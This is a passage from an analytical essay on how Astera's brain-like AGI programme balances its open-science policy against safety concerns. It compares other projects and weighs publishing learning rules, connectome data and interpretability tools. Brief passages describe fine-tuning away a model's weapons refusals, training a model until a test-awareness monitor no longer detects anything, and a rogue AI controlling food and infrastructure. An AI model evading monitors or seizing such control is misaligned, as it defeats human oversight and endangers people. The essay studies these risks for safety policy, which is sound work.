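Fitzgerald and colleagues rated Vicarious, Dileep George's former company, as one of the 18 active projects because its website discussed safety at length and promised "high standards of industrial safety". Vicarious made software for robots, and industrial safety is mostly about preventing a robot from injuring the people near it. That is a different problem from shaping what an AGI would want. The survey entry lists no safety researcher at Vicarious.

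Numenta, George's earlier company, was one of the four that dismissed the concern. Its leader, Jeff Hawkins, had written, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." He also thought humanity's survival might depend on building intelligent machines. These ratings date from 2020, and either company's successors may have taken a different view since.

LIDA, at the University of Memphis, has a better record of safety research than either. Its leader, Stan Franklin, worked with ethicists on how an AGI could make moral decisions, and a LIDA paper discusses how hard it is to define human ethics precisely enough to program. However, LIDA implements a psychological theory of consciousness and is only loosely based on the brain's circuits.

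The Human Brain Project, a European effort with a budget of about $1 billion over ten years, simulated the brain in detail. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not identify any position it held on AGI safety, but the project did examine how armed forces might misuse its openly published research.

The company VERSES builds on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) explains how alignment might work in such a system. An agent's preferences are part of its model of the world, as expectations about what will happen. An AI that learned a person's model would therefore learn what the person wanted, but it would still need a reason to help. The paper maps research questions for this whole approach, so it is not enough to put VERSES on the list.

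About five organisations, including Astera and GoodAI, have passed the stricter test at some time. GoodAI passes only if research on the AI race counts as alignment, WBAI only if its chair's work elsewhere counts, and DeepMind only for part of its history. Combining brain-like AGI work with alignment research is therefore rare, but Astera was not the first to do it.

Sharing code is much more common than doing safety research. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 33 published at least some of their code and another 5 supplied it on request. The table summarizes the main projects outside Astera and GoodAI. The information for the last four is from 2020.

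| Project | Builders | Safety staff | Public output on safety | Openness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WBAI** | Yamakawa and collaborators | Yamakawa | Papers and talks on coexistence with AI | Open development is its mission |
| **BrainCog** | Zeng's laboratory | Largely the same people | Empathy experiments and an alignment programme | Platform and vat experiment code public |
| **Early DeepMind** | Hassabis, Legg and colleagues | A dedicated team | Research on reward functions | Some code public |
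| **Vicarious** | George and colleagues | None named | Website statement | Some code public |
| **Numenta** | Hawkins and colleagues | None named | Hawkins's dismissal of the risk | Code public |
| **LIDA** | Franklin's group | Franklin, with outside ethicists | Papers on machine ethics | Registration required, and a licence for commercial use |
| **Human Brain Project** | European research consortium | None named for AGI | Report on military misuse | Account required for some resources |

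## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Sharing code is common among brain-inspired projects, but Astera expects its researchers to share nearly everything. The third and current version of its open-science policy, issued on 10 December 2025, requires them to release their work as soon as other people could reuse it (Astera, 2025). Astera also promises, in its account of its safety work, to assess possible harms and weigh the implications of releasing code or results. For most research the two rules lead to the same decision, but they could conflict over a discovery that brought AGI much closer, which is the kind of discovery Astera's AGI division exists to make.

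### The open-science policy and its exceptions

Astera's researchers release code under the MIT licence or a more permissive one, so anyone may copy, change or sell it, and they waive their rights to their data. They may not spend Astera's money or time on journal articles or list Astera as their affiliation in them. *Impact through openness*, a later summary, applies these rules to everyone the foundation pays, including grantees and contractors. The foundation also asks them to share failed attempts.

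Seemay Chou's reasons for banning journals, given in *Scientific Publishing* (Chou, 2025), are that they can keep results out of public discussion for more than a year and that they prefer tidy stories to an honest record of what happened. These reasons have little to do with AI risk. She contrasts journals with the response to a 2023 claim about a room-temperature superconductor, which other scientists tested and countered outside journals in less than a month. That speed helps when a claim may be false, but it could also let many laboratories get a dangerous method running within a month.

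Astera's policy has no exception for dangerous results. The closest it comes is an answer to a question about embargoes and sensitive data, which mentions privacy and security. Astera says there that delay generally goes against its values but that some situations may need "a more closed approach", and it tells researchers to discuss these with Prachee Avasthi, its head of open science. The answer is about data, whereas an AGI laboratory's most dangerous discovery would probably be an algorithm, though a generous reader could count an AI hazard as a security concern. The policy also contains no criteria for Avasthi to apply.

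Astera's ownership of the work might also allow it to withhold results. The foundation owns whatever its researchers create on the job and says it will publish this "appropriately to maximize social benefit". McCaleb could argue that withholding a dangerous algorithm benefits the public most. However, Astera uses the phrase to answer researchers who want to protect intellectual property or who leave mid-project, so it probably wasn't thinking of hazards.

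Researchers must release the code and data behind a finding by the time they mention them in public or report the finding to Astera in writing, which would make a safety review awkward. Taken literally, this requirement would force an engineer who wrote a report warning McCaleb about a dangerous algorithm to publish the algorithm at the same time. Astera surely did not intend this. The requirement makes sense for a grantee who might otherwise report a success and withhold the data for years, but nobody seems to have checked whether it conflicts with the promise to weigh harms.

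The two rules also differ on who decides. Astera tells researchers in its summary of the openness rules that they decide when work is ready to share, but its safety promise leaves the weighing to an unspecified "we". Neither rule covers cases where a researcher wants to publish and a colleague thinks the work is too dangerous.

### From no need to publish to a duty to share

In 2025, Astera's *AGI Program* described the Obelisk team as free from the need to publish results. Astera probably meant freedom from academic pressure, but the arrangement also let an engineer who was worried about the safety of a result withhold it without breaking a rule or explaining why. Astera also said it would consider the safety implications before releasing source code or results.

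When McCaleb announced Dileep George's appointment in February 2026, he placed the AGI work under Astera's commitment to open science. He argued that distributed work across the field would serve progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". This is probably true, but faster progress worries people who think AGI is coming too soon. A reader who wants more time for alignment research could accept McCaleb's argument and conclude that Astera should publish less.

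Astera still promises caution, but in slightly weaker terms. In 2025, it said it assessed risks "to ensure that we avoid danger". It still says it assesses them, but no longer states that purpose. This may only be a stylistic edit. The larger change is that Obelisk's results are now released by default if nobody raises a concern, whereas in 2025 they could stay private by default.

### A map of a reward circuit

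If Doris Tsao's neuroscientists mapped a circuit deep in the brain that makes an animal enjoy company, the open-science policy would have them deposit the data once others could use it, and a safety reviewer should welcome that. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They think these circuits could provide vital clues for designing reward functions.

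In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes hopes researchers will work out the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally with a very long gap between. If the cortex came first, engineers would have the learning algorithm without knowing how to make it compassionate. Releasing the connectome would help bring about the order he prefers.

The reviewer would still have to check what kind of reward circuit it was. Byrnes separates how the brain calculates a reward from how the reward then changes what the animal has learned. The second question concerns the learning algorithm, and he complains that almost all the best algorithm-minded researchers work on that side. A map of the cells that deliver reward signals to the cortex might therefore be of some use to someone trying to build a better learner.

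A wiring map of the cortex would probably not be of much use. Byrnes expects such maps to record mainly what an individual has learned, with only indirect evidence of how the learning happened. Both of Astera's rules would favour releasing one.

### A better learning rule

Suppose George's team finds a learning rule that needs a hundredth of the data a transformer does. This would be a success by the division's own standards, since one of the faults McCaleb lists in his announcement is that current AI needs massive datasets where people need a handful of examples. The team would put the code on GitHub under the MIT licence.

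A safety reviewer who accepted Byrnes's model of the brain would be alarmed, because the new rule might be a large part of the cortical algorithm that Byrnes, in *My AGI safety research*, calls the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. Astera could not recall the rule after release, because deleting the code would not remove copies that others had already made.

The reviewer might suggest a compromise: the team could announce what the system can do but keep the code private. The policy rules this out, since the code must be public by the time the team refers to it. The compromise is also risky, because knowing that something is possible can be enough to start people looking for it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recounts that Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee about a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe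 it. McPhee published the remark, which prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs.

The easiest way to keep the learning rule secret would be to decide that the code was not yet ready for reuse, because that would require neither an exception to the policy nor a written reason. If the team disagreed, George, who has authority over the division, could decide, or McCaleb could overrule him. A formal exception would go through Avasthi, whose job is to promote openness. Simplex and Byrnes could offer advice, but neither rule gives them a vote.

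It may be even harder to recognise the danger in time. Byrnes has argued against a proposed test that would treat an idea as hazardous only once it has worked on real AI systems at scale. He imagines a world with aeroplanes but no rockets. The first rockets are worse than the aeroplanes, and for a long time they don't fly at all, because nobody has invented the fuel. Each new component is progress, but none breaks a record.

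A team's new learning rule could at first lose to transformers on every benchmark. Astera wants researchers to publish work while a project is still under way. By the time anyone saw that the pieces were dangerous together, researchers could already have published most of them, with good reason to think each one harmless.

### A tool for reading networks

Publishing an interpretability tool would cause less trouble. Suppose Simplex builds a working monitor for a language model's estimate of whether someone is testing it. The monitor would protect very few people if only Simplex could run it, whereas releasing it would let other developers check their own models and let critics look for cases where it fails.

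Releasing the tool would have some downsides. A developer could use it to find and repair weak parts of a model, or keep training the model until the estimate no longer appeared. Someone might also use it to find and remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, but this is already cheap. Nielsen cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open language model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses.

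Any disagreement would probably be about timing. If the tool exposed a weakness in a widely used model, Simplex might want to tell the developer a few weeks before everyone else, as security researchers do with software flaws. Astera's exception for security concerns fits this case well but fits the learning rule poorly, even though the learning rule could do far more harm.

Astera could base a better procedure on existing work. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has published its internal policy on "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread, such as ideas that would bring AGI sooner. Conjecture said that very few people had tried to turn discussion of infohazards into a policy that organisations and individuals could follow. Byrnes, whom Astera employs, was among those who gave feedback on the policy, so he has already thought about how to write one.

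### Ideas that Herd and Byrnes kept back

Researchers have been deciding what to publish and what to withhold for years without a policy. The theory that Seth Herd left unpublished is about how the brain, which does many things at once, thinks one thought after another. In this theory, the neurons representing the current thought tire as they use up their resources, which lets other neurons start firing. The full pattern of the old thought influences which neurons fire next, so the next thought is usually related to it.

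At first Herd held the theory back because it was too vague to publish and did not fit the laboratory's funding. Later he decided not to publish it, to avoid speeding up AGI. He did publish related work, including a 2013 paper on how the brain selects its next thought. He has described the theory in outline, and now believes it would not have accelerated anything because language models have overtaken brain-like approaches.

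Developers of language models arrived at step-by-step reasoning without Herd's help, which suggests that his silence did little to delay them. But he relaxed because of a forecast about which kind of AI will win, and Astera is betting against that forecast. If George's team succeeds, an account of how the brain links thoughts could become valuable again. Herd's silence also kept other scientists from testing his theory.

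Byrnes refuses to discuss some aspects of how future AGI might work. He explains in *Endgame safety for AGI* that his opinions on them are all "either wrong or infohazards", meaning that any correct ones might bring AGI sooner and leave less time for alignment research.

Other alignment researchers sometimes tell him that they need the answers for their own safety work. He advises them to do something else until an AI researcher publishes the answers, or to plan for each possible answer. He imagines a piece of knowledge, X, that is a key ingredient of AGI and would also lead to an alignment idea, Y. If he says nothing, somebody will eventually publish X, and researchers can work on Y then. If a company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its safety team can work on Y, with more time because competitors don't have X.

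This argument works only if there is enough time to work out Y between the publication of X and the arrival of dangerous AGI. That is doubtful if AI rises to superintelligence very quickly, as Byrnes himself forecasts. He answers that some last-minute safety work is unavoidable, and that plenty of useful problems don't depend on X. One reader objected that people can't solve an engineering problem unless they are allowed to discuss it freely. Another agreed with Byrnes but thought alignment research needs some progress in AI to learn from, and would eventually have stalled if AI had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years.

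Byrnes publishes ideas when he thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides. He decides case by case, finds this stressful, and expects never to know whether he decided correctly, but he still prefers it to a blanket policy. Astera's open-science policy is close to one.

Byrnes also considers who is speaking. An unknown person who names the next great idea in AI does little harm even if the idea is right, because such claims are common and nobody listens. The same claim is more dangerous if it comes from a prominent scientist, someone who controls research funding, or a team that releases working code. Astera has a prominent head of AI and a lot of money, and it releases code, so by this standard it should be more careful than almost any individual who works there.

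He has written that the most hazardous AI work is done by obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models don't do anything very impressive. They are piecing together how the brain works, and fully understanding it would be enough to build transformative AI. This description would fit quite a few of the people Astera wants to hire.

Astera says that everything it funds is released openly, but it funds Byrnes, who keeps some ideas to himself. He can probably do this within the policy by not writing them down, since it covers outputs such as code, data and text. This avoids a confrontation but leaves no record of what he has withheld or why.

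### GoodAI's open contest

GoodAI chose to run its contest on the AI race openly, and everyone who entered gave it permission to publish their submission online so that others could learn from it or build on it. Openness suited the subject, because a proposal for cooperation between developers is useless unless they hear about it, and public criticism can expose its gaps. Also, few of the ideas could have helped anyone build an AI.

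The earlier round on gradual learning was riskier in principle, because a successful agent might have contained something like the hypothetical learning rule at Astera. GoodAI's results page has downloadable code from two of the four finalists, Andrés del Campo Novales and Susumu Katayama. Publishing it was probably harmless, because no agent solved all the tasks. If one had, GoodAI would have had to decide whether to publish its code, a choice like the one George's team may face.

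GoodAI has also published some of its own designs, including Badger. These papers are weak evidence of whether it would publish a breakthrough, because a company competing to build AGI has a strong commercial reason to keep its best idea secret.

### Nielsen's objection to alignment work

Byrnes and Herd withheld ideas about how to build AGI but assumed that alignment research is usually safe to share. Michael Nielsen, their fellow researcher at Astera, thinks much alignment research is part of the problem. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, whether people or the machine used that power.

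Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of the world can serve good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and people could not have had the benefits without the danger. A superintelligence would make discoveries much faster, and sooner or later it might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology capable of killing most of humanity.

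An aligned system might refuse to help anyone look for one, but Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and others to build systems that don't refuse. In *Which Future?* he gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its makers left out the genomes of all viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells, and the model was extremely bad at generating viruses that infect people. But they also released the model and its training code, and Nielsen is nearly certain that someone could quickly undo the protection by training the model on the missing genomes.

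Alignment work also makes AI easier to sell. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, the media and governments to accept, and its success helped start a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety". Companies will pay for it anyway, so he thinks one more researcher would do more good by working on governance or society's defences. He compares the problem to fire. The United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, much of it built into homes and workplaces, instead of relying on safe matches.

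Byrnes replied that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its motives matter more than anything else, so alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a means to safety, and that the market would still supply plenty of alignment. He added that alignment work had probably brought such a superintelligence closer, though it may also have made domination by a single system less likely.

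Another reader suggested that an aligned superintelligence could foresee which technologies were dangerous and decline to develop them, but this doesn't address Nielsen's worry that somebody else will build a less scrupulous system. The same reader thought a rogue AI might not need exotic technology, because AIs that already ran the robots and infrastructure could cut people off from what they need to live. This point is harder for Nielsen to answer, since better defences against engineered viruses would not help much against AIs that controlled the food supply.

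Nielsen's argument is persuasive for research that makes today's products more pleasant to use. It is much weaker against Byrnes's work, because companies don't need a theory of the hypothalamus to sell chatbots and so are unlikely to develop one. Simplex's work is an intermediate case, because developers would pay for a tool that explained why their models misbehave.

Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. This test is also useful for deciding what to publish. Releasing an interpretability tool does some of both, because universities and governments could use it, but so could the companies with the largest models, and they need not share anything in return.

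He is cautious about details in his own work. He gave *Which Future?* as a talk at Astera in January 2026 and removed a section on particular pandemic viruses before publishing it. The facts were all public already, but he saw no good reason to collect them in one place. He noted that critics can call a warning vague if it omits such details and irresponsible if it includes them.

Nielsen is less cautious about AI models. He somewhat reluctantly favours open-source frontier models, partly because outsiders can test them more harshly and openly than a company's private ones. This seems hard to reconcile with the cheap retraining he cites from Esvelt's group, and he says he has low confidence that open source helps.

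### How much secrecy can achieve

Nobody has a complete solution to alignment, which is a good reason to publish partial ones. A group that keeps its partial solutions secret is betting that it can find the rest without outside help or criticism. But publications also reach the people building more powerful AI. For language models this may not matter much, since the builders probably have most of the useful ideas already. Far fewer people work on brain-like AGI, so a safety researcher in that field is more likely to know something that the large laboratories don't.

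Authors cannot choose their readers. Nielsen says that Chris Olah and Greg Brockman both credit his book about neural networks with helping to bring them into the field. Olah became a leading interpretability researcher, and Brockman co-founded OpenAI.

Secrecy can gain time, but its value depends on who uses it. A reader of *Endgame safety for AGI* imagined AI systems doing much of the research themselves. If three organisations had the best models and one of them cared mainly about safety, about a third of the automated research might go to safety. If this stage came two years later, when two more large companies and three start-ups had caught up, the share might be only an eighth. This estimate ignores the organisations' sizes, but it shows how a delay could help less careful developers.

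Secrecy also protects poor decisions from criticism. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can watch and criticise the people in charge. Scientists could do alignment research on the newest models and challenge the developer's case that they are safe, while the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would be kept from terrorists. Astera would have to change its policy to adopt this, because its researchers currently cannot describe a result in public while keeping the code private.

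A smaller reform would build on a spreadsheet Astera's researchers already keep. It lists the work they have produced, and they share it with the open-science team. They could keep a second, confidential list of results they had held back, recording who made each decision, why, and when to reconsider it. A trusted outsider could inspect the list without publishing its contents. Herd's theory would have been a good candidate for the list, since George's work could give Herd a reason to change his mind again about how dangerous the theory is.
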